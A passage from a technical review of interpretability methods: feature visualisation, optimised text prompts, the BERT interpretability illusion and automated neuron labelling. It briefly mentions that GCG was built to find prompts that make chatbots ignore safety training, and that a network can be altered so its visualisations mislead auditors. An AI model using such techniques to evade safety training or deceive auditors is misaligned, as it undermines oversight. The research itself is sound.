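All these tests of inner units assume that it makes sense to explain a single neuron or channel. If networks spread their features over many neurons, a participant may fail because the unit has no single meaning. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which retells the MACO experiment, warns for this reason that testing neuron by neuron may be inadvisable. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel argue that the approach cannot be entirely misguided, because people did better than chance, but they accept that this does not rule out other arrangements of features.

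In a first exploratory comparison, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference between the automatic scores of a network's own units and those of the latents of two kinds of sparse autoencoder. If single neurons are the problem, the latents should be easier to predict. However, the score measures how alike the pictures look, so it might miss other kinds of improvement.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested such latents with a more graded task, in which participants rated the activation in each part of a picture as low, medium or high. This makes it harder to find the answer by elimination. The study covered only two latents, one for leafless branches and one for water, and both were among the most active. Even so, the task took 25 minutes on average. The study began with 21 participants, so it is more useful as a model for later studies than as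 evidence about latents in general.

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 377 people whose answers passed the checks and about 6,000 latents from six vision transformers. For each latent, people saw a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it is active. Some then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the latent to be active, while others wrote a short description of what it responds to. With no second photograph to reject, people couldn't answer by elimination.

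The score for a click depends on how the heatmap's value at that point ranks among all the values in the picture. A click on a point with the average value scores 0.5, and a click on the highest value scores 1. If the average lies at the 70th percentile, as it might when the latent is active only in a small area, a click at the 85th percentile is halfway from the average to the top and scores 0.75. This puts latents active in a small spot on the same scale as latents active across half the picture.

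An ordinary transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs had a median score of 0.86. Four general-purpose models of about the same size, trained on larger and more varied data, scored between 0.71 and 0.80. They also did worse when Colin and colleagues measured how well people's descriptions fitted the pictures and how much people agreed with each other. A smaller network, also trained on labelled photographs, scored 0.80, so the larger network was easier to understand in this one comparison.

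These results support the earlier finding that networks do not automatically become easier to understand as they get better, though they provide little evidence about size, since five of the six networks are about equally large. Six networks are also too few to support Colin and colleagues' stronger conclusion that capability and interpretability are unrelated. The correlation between click scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which is not significant in such a small sample but is hardly evidence of no relationship. Click scores correlated much more strongly with how concentrated the activations were, with people doing better on networks whose latents are active in small, well-defined areas.

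Every participant saw the synthetic image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so the study cannot show how much the synthetic image contributed. Participants' own sense of understanding was a poor check on whether they had understood. They were most confident about their descriptions of latents from a model called DINOv2, which ranked last for both clicks and agreement between descriptions.

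## Do visualisations reflect how a network processes ordinary images?

Synthetic images may help people less than photographs do partly because the network processes the two differently. A visualisation of the "cat" output and a photograph of a cat can both raise the cat logit, but they might do so through different units in earlier layers. The visualisation would then show one way to raise the logit, which need not be the way photographs of cats raise it. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in GoogLeNet and worked out mathematically how much anyone can infer about a unit from the inputs that activate it most and least.

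### Comparing activations layer by layer

Photographs of the same class have some things in common. Most cats have visible paws, so if a network has units for paws, most photographs of cats should activate them, and a good visualisation of the "cat" output should activate them too. Geirhos and colleagues recorded the activations in every layer of GoogLeNet and measured how similar they were for three kinds of pair:

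- two photographs of the same class
- two photographs of different classes
- a visualisation of a class and a photograph of that class

They used class outputs because we know in advance what each one is supposed to respond to, such as cats for the "cat" output. Nobody has decided what a channel in the middle of the network should respond to.

Their measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each activation with its rank within the layer and measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. Without ties, the formula is

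ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of neurons and *d*ᵢ is the difference between neuron *i*'s two ranks. Take a made-up layer of four neurons, in which one photograph of a cat produces the activations 9, 4, 1 and 0. Other images compare with it as follows:

| Image | Activations | Correlation with the first cat photograph | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second photograph of a cat | 6, 7, 2, 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
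| Visualisation of "cat" | 30, 0, 2, 9 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Photograph of a pizza | 5, 0, 8, 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column sets the similarity between photographs of different classes to 0 and the similarity between photographs of the same class to 1:

rescaled similarity = (ρ_visualisation − ρ_different) / (ρ_same − ρ_different)

Because only ranks count, the visualisation loses nothing for producing an activation of 30 where the photographs produce 9 and 6.

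Geirhos and colleagues tested ten randomly chosen classes, with ten visualisations of each, and used only photographs that GoogLeNet classified correctly. They compared a sample of the pairs of photographs because comparing every pair in ImageNet's validation set, in all 138 layers and sublayers, would have taken about 1,800 years.

In the first two thirds of the network, the rescaled similarity was close to 0, meaning that photographs of a class resembled its visualisations about as little as they resembled photographs of unrelated things. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, gave the same result.

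The late rise is not very reassuring, because the search maximises a class logit, which is a weighted sum of the activations just before it, so those activations have to move towards a pattern that increases it. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that different paths through the network can produce similar activations in late layers. They would accept a visualisation with unusual edges or colours, which matter mostly to early layers, but the mismatch continues into layers where they would expect images of one class to share recognisable parts. They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

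A visualisation can be easy to interpret, and stay stable when the settings change, yet still activate the middle of the network in a way that photographs do not. Looking at the visualisations would not reveal this difference. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports that class visualisations from three standard classifiers stayed broadly stable across settings and were easy to interpret as the intended class.

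### How much does a low similarity show?

A reviewer suggested that the visualisations might fail the check simply because they don't look like photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers are 10% to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only photographs of things that belong to no ImageNet class. Within each collection, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. So an ordinary change in the kind of photograph does not seem enough to produce the low scores.

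This control is weaker than it looks, because it compares unfamiliar photographs with other photographs from the same collection. Two pencil drawings of cats might activate a network in similar ways even if neither resembled a photograph of a cat. The check on visualisations is more like comparing drawings with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also accept that visualisations may differ from ImageNet photographs far more than NINCO images do.

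A fourth kind of pair, a visualisation of one class and a photograph of another, would have helped. Suppose that, in some layer, photographs of cats have a correlation of 0.3 with each other and 0.1 with photographs of pizzas, and that the cat visualisation has a correlation of 0.1 with the photographs of cats. The check then gives the visualisation a rescaled similarity of 0, whatever its correlation with the photographs of pizzas. If that correlation is also 0.1, nothing about the visualisation's activations in this layer is specific to cats. If it is −0.1, the visualisation resembles cats more than pizzas, but its unnatural style lowers its similarity to photographs of every kind.

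The rescaling can also magnify small differences. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the similarities for same-class and different-class photographs were less than 0.01 apart. In a layer where they are 0.02 apart, a 0.01 change in similarity still moves a visualisation halfway along the scale.

The result is therefore good evidence that GoogLeNet processes these visualisations differently from typical photographs of the same class. It is weaker evidence that the visualisations have nothing in common with their class until late in the network. The test covered only ten class outputs of one network and one visualisation method, so results could be better or worse for other networks, other methods or channels inside the network.

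### Images designed to resemble photographs inside the network

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied a version of the check to a method that starts from a photograph *x*₀ and maximises

*f*(*x*) − λ‖*a*(*x*) − *a*(*x*₀)‖

where *a*(*x*) is the list of activations in a chosen layer, usually an early one. The second term penalises the image if its activations in that layer move away from those of the photograph. (The method also applies random crops and noise to both images.) Averaged over all layers, conventional visualisations of a class again had low correlations with photographs of it. The accentuated images did so well that they resembled the photographs more than the photographs resembled one another.

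The method was partly built to produce this similarity, since both the starting photograph and the penalty favour natural activations. The penalty seems necessary, because with λ = 0 the images drifted towards ordinary visualisations. But it applies to only one layer, so the similarity in other layers is a real result. VITAL, which matches the activations of photographs in several layers, would have a similar advantage on this check. The most informative test of such a method would use layers that it does not try to match.

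An image can pass the check and still be a poor explanation. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic visualisation of cows on grass would pass, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. *Feature Accentuation* describes a similar case, in which raising the "school bus" logit in a photograph of an iguana made parts of the picture look like a school bus, although the network had detected nothing bus-like in the original. To correct this, the paper shows only the regions that a separate heatmap marked as already contributing to the logit.

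The photographs that most activate a unit did not help people very much either. In one experiment, participants had to predict which of two photographs would strongly activate a unit when neither resembled the unit's top examples. They were right 58% of the time with accentuated images, 56% with the most activating photographs and 50% with no explanation. The standard errors were about five percentage points.

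Geirhos and colleagues recommended running their check on every new visualisation method, but it does not seem to have become a standard test. When Görgün and colleagues evaluated VITAL in 2025, they instead compared activations in one layer, the second-to-last, and wrote that the field still lacked clearly defined metrics. They drew a two-dimensional map of these activations for five breeds of dog. The 2017 method's images for all five breeds fell on a single point, far from any photograph, while VITAL's fell among photographs of the right breed. Such maps can distort distances, but this one suggests that older visualisations can remain unlike photographs even near the end of a network. Zhou and colleagues (2026) call a set of images faithful if it activates the feature strongly enough on average. This is much easier to achieve, since an image can do so without resembling photographs in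 any earlier layer.

### What do the two extremes reveal about the rest?

If a better method produced images that the network processes exactly like photographs, would the single best image be enough to understand a unit? "Understand" is vague, so Geirhos and colleagues use a testable criterion instead, which is that someone who understands a unit should be able to predict, at least roughly, its activation for a new input.

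Suppose a unit has one input *x* between 0 and 1, and a perfect search has found that its lowest activation is 0 at *x* = 0 and its highest is 1 at *x* = 1. We also know that the activation never falls as *x* rises and that its graph consists of straight pieces. What is the activation at *x* = 0.5?

At least two very different units fit everything we know. The graph of unit *f* runs from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.01) and then climbs steeply to (1, 1). The graph of unit *g* climbs steeply from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.99) and then runs almost level to (1, 1). At *x* = 0.5, *f* has an activation of about 0.006 and *g* about 0.994. The gap is the same everywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, so a single guess at the activation there, such as 0.5, is off by at least 0.49 for one of the units. Their visualisations are identical, even though *f* is highly selective and *g* responds to nearly everything.

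Neither unit is exotic. A network can produce each of them from two neurons of the usual kind (with rounded weights):

*f*(*x*) = 0.011 · max(0, *x*) + 9.889 · max(0, *x* − 0.9)

*g*(*x*) = 9.9 · max(0, *x*) − 9.889 · max(0, *x* − 0.1)

The general theorem covers inputs with any number of pixels, each between 0 and 1. Let *x*_min and *x*_max be the inputs that give a unit *f* its lowest and highest activations, *f*_min and *f*_max. A perfect visualisation supplies these four facts:

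Φ(*f*) = (*x*_min, *x*_max, *f*_min, *f*_max)

One simple rule is to predict the halfway value for every input. It can never be wrong by more than half the range:

|*f*(*x*) − (*f*_min + *f*_max)/2| ≤ (*f*_max − *f*_min)/2

This rule ignores *x*_min and *x*_max, so it would work just as well for someone who had never seen the images. The theorem shows that looking at them cannot improve the guarantee. Let *D* be any rule that turns the four facts into a prediction *D*(*x*) for every input. For every unit *f* of a given type, there is a unit *g* of the same type with Φ(*g*) = Φ(*f*) and

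maxₓ |*g*(*x*) − *D*(*x*)| ≥ (*g*_max − *g*_min)/2

The proof uses pairs of units like the one above, but with flat stretches in their graphs, so that at some input their activations differ by the whole range. A rule that uses only the four facts must make the same prediction for both units, so at that input it is off by at least half the range for at least one of them.

Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether knowing more about the unit helps to predict its activation. In their table, the answers are the same for exact prediction and for prediction to within a small error, so the two share one column here.

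| What we know about the unit | Can we reliably predict its activation? | Can we reliably tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to fit data | No | No |
| Its activation changes at no more than a known rate *L* | No | Only if *L* is small |
| It is made of straight or flat pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
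| It never changes between rising and falling (monotonic) | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine, with more than one input | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The row for neural networks follows from the one for piecewise affine functions, because a large enough network can reproduce any such function. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Requiring convexity rules out units like *g* and reduces the theorem's unavoidable error from half of the range to a quarter, which is still far too large for reliable prediction.

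Knowing the maximum rate of change *L* helps only when *L* is small. For the unit with one input, if *L* = 1.5, the activation at 0.9 must be at least 0.85, because it has to reach 1 within the remaining 0.1. The activation at 0.5 must be between 0.25 and 0.75. If *L* = 2, the activation at 0.5 could be anything from 0 to 1. Ordinary image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, so their *L* is unlikely to be small enough. Training a network to withstand adversarial examples should make its visualisations somewhat more reliable by this standard.

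It may be surprising that even an affine unit, which is just a weighted sum plus a constant, defeats the method once it has two inputs. Consider these two:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 0.99*x*₁ + 0.01(1 − *x*₂)

*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 0.01*x*₁ + 0.99(1 − *x*₂)

Units *f* and *g* both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) *f* is 0.99 and *g* is 0.01. Unit *f* depends almost entirely on the first pixel and unit *g* on the second, and the two extremes do not show this difference.

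This failure comes from limiting each pixel separately, which pushes the best input into a corner whatever the exact weights are. If the input's overall length is limited instead, the best input for an affine unit points in the direction of its weights, as it did for the unit with weights (3, 4). Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could therefore make affine units predictable. At least for these units, a constraint that researchers add to make images legible can also make them more informative.

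### A missing guarantee

The theorem shows that visualisations come without a guarantee, but it doesn't show that they are useless. It concerns the worst unit that fits the known facts and the worst input to that unit. That input may be an image of noise that no camera would ever take, and a researcher may not care how the unit responds to it.

The row for trained networks is also less realistic than it sounds, because it covers every network that best fits some dataset, and that dataset can contain anything. Real classifiers learn from photographs by a particular procedure, which may make units like *f* much more common than units like *g*, or the reverse. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves this open, but reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, and that each belongs to a large family. This makes the counterexamples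 plausible but doesn't show how often they occur.

This is why the theorem does not conflict with the finding that people can predict units' behaviour from their visualisations better than chance. For any unit that people predict well, there is a possible unit with the same visualisation that they would predict badly, but it may not exist in any trained network. However, someone who controls a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. Ordinary training is not designed to make visualisations misleading, so the danger is greatest when an auditor has to rely on a network that somebody else supplied.

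Researchers also know more than the four facts in Φ(*f*), because they can run the network on as many photographs as they like. In the example with one input, a single measurement at *x* = 0.5 would distinguish *f* from *g*. But more measurements do not restore the guarantee, because a complicated enough function can match any finite set of them and still behave unexpectedly between them. Geirhos and colleagues say that their results extend to the photographs that activate a unit most, so the theorem is no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images. Nearly every method that generalises from examples would fail to meet the same standard unless it made some assumption about the unit.

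One testable implication of the theory is that simpler units should be easier to understand. An affine unit has the same gradient everywhere, so Geirhos and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed direction in 84 GoogLeNet units whose responses people had already tried to predict. They started a search from each unit's 20 most activating photographs and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps. People did better on units whose gradients turned less at the beginning of the search, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and people's scores. But the association weakened when they included all 512 steps, and the straightness of the whole path was unrelated to people's scores. They call this very preliminary evidence, which seems right, especially as they looked at many path lengths.

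Another way forward is to give up the single best image. The tilted distribution that Zhou and colleagues propose, *q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · exp(β*f*(*x*)), contains far more information than the location of a maximum. Rearranging the formula gives

*f*(*x*) = (1/β) · log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)) + constant

Someone who knew both distributions exactly could calculate the unit's activation for every natural image, up to a constant shared by all of them. Nobody knows them exactly, and a person who looks at a few samples still has to generalise from them. But the samples come from the range of images the researcher wants to understand, while an image that maximises activation may lie well outside it.

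### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore but not to confirm, and always combining it with other methods, including photographs. To explore, a researcher uses an image to guess what a unit detects, then looks for evidence that does not depend on the image. The researcher would be using the image to confirm if they concluded that the unit detects snouts because the image looks like a snout.

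This advice is easier to defend than their broader claim that visualisations do not explain how a network processes natural images, because it does not depend on how we interpret the low similarity scores. An image that the network processes strangely can still suggest a hypothesis, as long as we test that hypothesis on ordinary images. Nguyen and colleagues did this when they followed up their synthetic images of branches without birds by erasing the bird from a real photograph.

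*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), a more recent example of combining methods, interprets units using both visualisations and photographs. The photographs are sampled at random from ten equal intervals between zero and the highest activation observed, so they include some that activate the unit only moderately.

Visualisations can be more informative when researchers already know what a part of the system should respond to. Bladon and Bent could compare their images for TRIBE v2, the model that predicts brain activity, with findings from decades of neuroscience. The images for four successive visual areas changed from small edges to larger, more organised curves, as expected. For an area that responds to motion, all five searches produced streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, although the method could make only still images. These matches are some evidence that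 the model has learned how the brain's visual areas differ, even though Bladon and Bent knew which area each image was for when they judged it.

The images for the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes and buildings, were harder to interpret. They showed parallel lines and were more consistent across the five searches than those for any other region. Bladon and Bent declined to interpret the lines as architecture. Someone who had only the images might have labelled the region a line detector, and the consistency across searches would have made that label look well supported.

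## Does reading the top-activating text work for language models?

To find out what a unit in a language model detects, researchers can again either build an input that activates it or look for one in existing text. Building one is harder than for images, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. Most researchers therefore read the texts that activate the unit most strongly, or have another language model read them.

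### Why gradient ascent fails on text

*What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) compares images and text as inputs. A pixel can change from green to red in small steps, each of which is also a colour, but there is no similar series of words between "green" and "red".

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and researchers can compute a gradient for those numbers. Suppose the embedding of "green" is (1, 0) and that of "red" is (0, 1). A small step might lead from "green" to (0.9, 0.1), which is not the embedding of any token. Rounding to the nearest token gives "green" again, which undoes the step. After many steps without rounding, the point may be far from every token, and rounding it then can undo the increase in activation that those steps produced.

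One workaround is to relax the tokens, so that each position in the text holds a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The search adjusts a score for each token. The program divides the scores by a number called the temperature, and softmax turns the results into weights. With three tokens whose scores are 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 5 gives weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, so the search can explore mixtures. At a temperature of 0.2, the first token has a weight of 0.99. Lowering the temperature slowly should therefore turn the mixture into real text.

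Bäuerle and Wexler tried this on BERT, a language model Google published in 2018. They started the search from sentences that already activated a neuron strongly, but it often failed to recover even the starting activation. In one run that changed a single word, the best choice was "hands", but the search gave it a very low weight early on and could not return to it. It ended up choosing among three word fragments that hardly activated the neuron. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the tokens with the most similar embeddings. A gradient is little help in finding such a token because the activation does not rise on the way to it.

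### Swapping one token at a time

The more successful methods keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to suggest replacements. They build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which other researchers had developed to find prompts that make chatbots ignore their safety training. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted it to units inside a model. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), works as follows:

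1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens.
2. For every position in each prompt, use the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would improve the prompt, and shortlist the best 512.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, each with one token replaced by one from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on all the copies and keep the best ones.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt, to help the search escape from local maxima.

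Prompts chosen only for their activation tend to be gibberish, so "best" in step 4 includes a fluency penalty. The search maximises

*f*(*t*) − (λ/*n*) Σᵢ −log *p*(*t*ᵢ)

where *f*(*t*) is the unit's activation for the prompt *t*, *n* is the number of tokens, and *p*(*t*ᵢ) is the probability that a language model gives to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. The average of −log *p*(*t*ᵢ) is the prompt's cross-entropy, which is high if the text is hard to predict. Nobody knows in advance how strong the penalty should be for a given unit, so each of the eight prompts has its own λ, from 0.1 to 10. The result is a range of prompts, from fairly natural ones to gibberish with a higher activation.

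Researchers often measure fluency by perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy. The cross-entropy of 12-token passages from a large collection of ordinary text averages 3.7, which is a perplexity of about 40.

### What the optimised prompts look like

Thompson and colleagues applied EPO to Pythia-12B, an openly available language model. In one test, they searched for prompts that would make the model predict "dog" next, excluding any that contained the word. One result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", with a perplexity of 91. A prompt with a higher score began "canine reading Bh triv" and had a perplexity of almost 19,000. The first word of each prompt is easy to connect with dogs (*animaux* is French for "animals"), but the rest is not.

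The most informative case is a neuron in layer 10. Over 60 searches, the strongest prompts contained "for example", "i.e.", "eg" or the Spanish "ejemplo", and some contained misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie for example" also activated the neuron strongly, which suggests that it adds up evidence from several phrases. A person reading a corpus would be unlikely to find these combinations. At the same level of fluency, the optimised prompts exceeded the best texts from a 500-million-token corpus by 1 to 1.5 units of activation.

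The label "example" fits only activations above about 5, though. Many unrelated prompts activate the neuron up to that level, so it has the same problem as the units in image models that respond to one thing at their maximum and to others below it. For a neuron in layer 3, even the prompts that activated it most had no clear theme. They contained list numbers, words for components such as "modules", and the word "depending".

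The searches were also unreliable. In the 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, depending on the random start. Thompson and colleagues also searched for prompts that matched random directions in activation space. When they accepted only reasonably fluent prompts, searching 100 million tokens of real text worked slightly better than EPO.

### Later versions of the search

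In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested EPO and two extensions on 205 sparse autoencoder latents. One extension periodically keeps the tokens that activate the latent most, plus a few others, and has a second language model rewrite the rest. All three versions found prompts with higher activations than the top texts from a corpus for about 95% of the latents. The top texts for one latent suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but prompts that mentioned famous people from the past activated it more, so a label based on the corpus would have been too narrow.

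The comparison allowed prompts with a cross-entropy of up to 9, a perplexity of about 8,000. Fluency scores depend on the model used, but this limit is far above the average Thompson and colleagues report for ordinary text, so some of the winning prompts may be very unnatural.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, studied why these searches get stuck, using 486 latents from Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Swaps that the gradient ranked near the top improved the prompt hardly more often than others on the shortlist, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the large improvements. Two searches that started from the same prompt could also reach very different activations.

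Their own method first builds prompts by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability, which needs no gradient, and then swaps tokens. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of the latents and than EPO on 79%. The prompts are still odd. One that activates a latent for Marvel films and a latent for magnets contains the words "Stark magnet first unveiled".

Cardoso and colleagues also had three raters judge how clearly prompts for 60 latents showed the pattern each latent responds to. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not make its prompts clearer, and stronger penalties lowered the activation. Without the penalty, prompts with higher activations tended to be clearer (correlation 0.65). This suggests that gibberish is often a sign of a failed search, and that a good search finds readable prompts without a fluency penalty.

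That may be true of latents, which are supposed to respond to one pattern each, but not of neurons. The raters also saw a description of each latent and its top texts before judging the prompts, so they could check each prompt for a known pattern. This is easier than working out an unknown pattern from the prompt alone.

Optimised prompts have also remained uncommon because they are slow to produce. EPO takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor for one run on one unit, whereas one pass through a corpus finds the top texts for thousands of units at once.

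### One neuron, three meanings

Reading the top texts seems safer than interpreting strange prompts, because people wrote the texts and the model is meant to handle text of that kind. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) first ran about 164,000 questions from Quora through BERT and looked at those that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer. The top questions were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song meanings" would have been a natural label for the neuron.

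They then repeated the search with sentences from Wikipedia. The top sentences were about a football stadium, a wartime pilot and a record contract, and each opened with a date. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described people taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. The model and the neuron were the same each time, and each set of sentences had an obvious theme.

To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. BERT adds a special token to the start of each sentence, and they used the 768 activations at that token in the last layer to represent the sentence. They then made sets of ten sentences, choosing either those that most activated a random neuron, those that scored highest along a random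 direction in activation space, or ten at random. Two people looked at each set for a shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not how the set had been made.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both people saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
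| Highest score along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

People saw far fewer patterns in random sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But the patterns changed from corpus to corpus. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. There were only five to eight neuron sets from each corpus, so the exact average matters less than the fact that such changes were common.

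The top sentences for randomly chosen directions had a pattern as often as those for neurons, although we wouldn't expect a random direction to be a feature. A clear theme in the top texts is therefore weak evidence that a unit is a meaningful part of the model, even when everyone agrees on the theme.

### Where the illusion comes from

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the corpora, to the way BERT arranges sentences, and to the people who read them.

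Each corpus covers a narrow part of the language, and its sentences occupy their own region of BERT's activation space. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its activations. A neuron's top-activating sentences therefore come from a different region in each corpus.

This explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so they form clusters, and the sentences that lie furthest in any direction are likely to come from the same cluster. Imagine an activation space with two dimensions and two small corpora:

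| Corpus | Topic | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | songs | (4, 1) |
| Questions | cooking | (1, 4) |
| Encyclopaedia | football | (3, −3) |
| Encyclopaedia | wars | (−3, 3) |

The first neuron is the horizontal axis. Its top-activating sentences are about songs in the first corpus and football in the second. The second neuron seems to detect cooking in one corpus and wars in the other. Almost any direction between the axes would also give top-activating sentences with a clear theme, although no direction in this space represents any of the four topics.

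Bolukbasi and colleagues call a concept "local" if its sentences form a cluster without lying along any particular direction. They call it "global" if its sentences become more common the further one moves in some direction, wherever one starts, and "dataset-level" if this is true only within one corpus. To check whether clusters were behind the patterns, they compared the distances between a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions where people had seen a pattern. This supports the explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the illusion clusters account for.

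A few unusual sentences also ranked in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question, about a word in a Dr. Dre song, did so for 56 of the 768 neurons. The most extreme 1% of questions filled 48% of top-ten places. However, the illusion remained when the researchers removed that 1%, and even 10%.

Finally, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One person found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another found 40 in 25 sets (a set can contain more than one). Some of these patterns may come more from the reader than from the sentences.

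BERT may still have some consistent directions. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common token, the token became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, in all four corpora. Chance alone would produce almost no such pairs. But the most consistent tokens were words such as "can", "is" and "that", which a person looking for a topic in ten sentences would probably ignore.

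The study used a single list of activations per sentence, mostly from the last layer of one model. Researchers now usually use larger and more varied corpora and record a unit's activation at every token, which makes it easier to see what the unit responds to. Both changes should help, but neither guarantees that the corpus contains everything that activates the unit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still cites the BERT result as a reason not to rely on top examples alone.

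### Labels written by another model

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the reading of top texts for GPT-2 XL, an older model from OpenAI. The process has three steps:

1. An explainer model, GPT-4, reads texts that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short label.
2. A simulator, also GPT-4, sees only the label and some other texts, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
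3. The program computes the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This is the label's score, and it is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together.

The method makes a label testable, because a vague or wrong label should lead to poor predictions. OpenAI said that the vast majority of labels for the 307,200 neurons scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives an average score of 0.147 for layer 10. Scores also fell sharply when the researchers applied the method to larger models.

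A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the explainer did badly, since a neuron that responds to several unrelated things may have no good short label. High scores are a problem too, because Bills and colleagues often tested the simulator on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. They did this because most neurons are inactive on most text, so a purely random sample would contain few activations to predict.

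*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how a wrong label can pass this test. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test uses five top texts, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one text in a thousand mentions "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts will expose the mistake. The label will nearly always get a perfect score, although one of the two years it names does not activate the neuron.

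One test covered 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8, using sentences written to fit each label and sentences that actually activated the neuron. Only 64% of the phrases that fitted a label activated its neuron, and the labels covered only 50% of the phrases that did activate it. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it was active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among these labels, the original scores were almost uncorrelated with accuracy on the new test (−0.1). All of the labels had high scores, which makes a strong correlation less likely, but a score above 0.8 evidently does not make a label reliable.

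### Do newer labels do better?

Recent work mostly labels the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, but the old mistakes still occur. The public website Neuronpedia has labels for many latents, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that they come from the method of Bills and colleagues. Graham and colleagues found a latent that responds mostly to the number "1" but whose Neuronpedia label describes something else. When they gave GPT-4o the label and the top-activating texts and asked for a prompt that would strongly activate the latent, the label misled it.

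*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two similar failures. One latent had a label about web development, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it. It responds to code in the programming language Dart. Another was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but detects the word "Hates" in film titles. Because "Hates" is such a verb, the label fits the top texts even though it is wrong. These examples come from researchers promoting a better explainer, so they do not show how common such errors are.

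Giving the explainer top-activating texts can appear to work better than it does. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), labels for text neurons scored 0.240 when the explainer was given top examples and 0.149 when it was given random ones. But the test examples also came from the top 20, so a label that described only the strongest activations would not have scored lower for leaving out the rest.

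Some newer methods test a label before accepting it. *SAGE* (2025) criticises labels written in a single pass because they are unchecked and miss latents with several triggers. Its program proposes several hypotheses, tests them on the model and revises them. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead trains a model to turn a latent's direction into a description without using top texts. This removes the bias towards the strongest activations, but the description still needs testing against what the latent does.

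A better explainer cannot fix every failure. *DECODE* (2026) points out that latents have no correct label to compare with, and that some respond to a mixture of texts with no coherent pattern. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the label or the latent is bad.

### Reading below the top

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared the 512 neurons of a very small, one-layer language model with the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They noticed that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if you read only their top-activating texts. To avoid being misled in this way, they divided the range from zero to a unit's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled texts from each.

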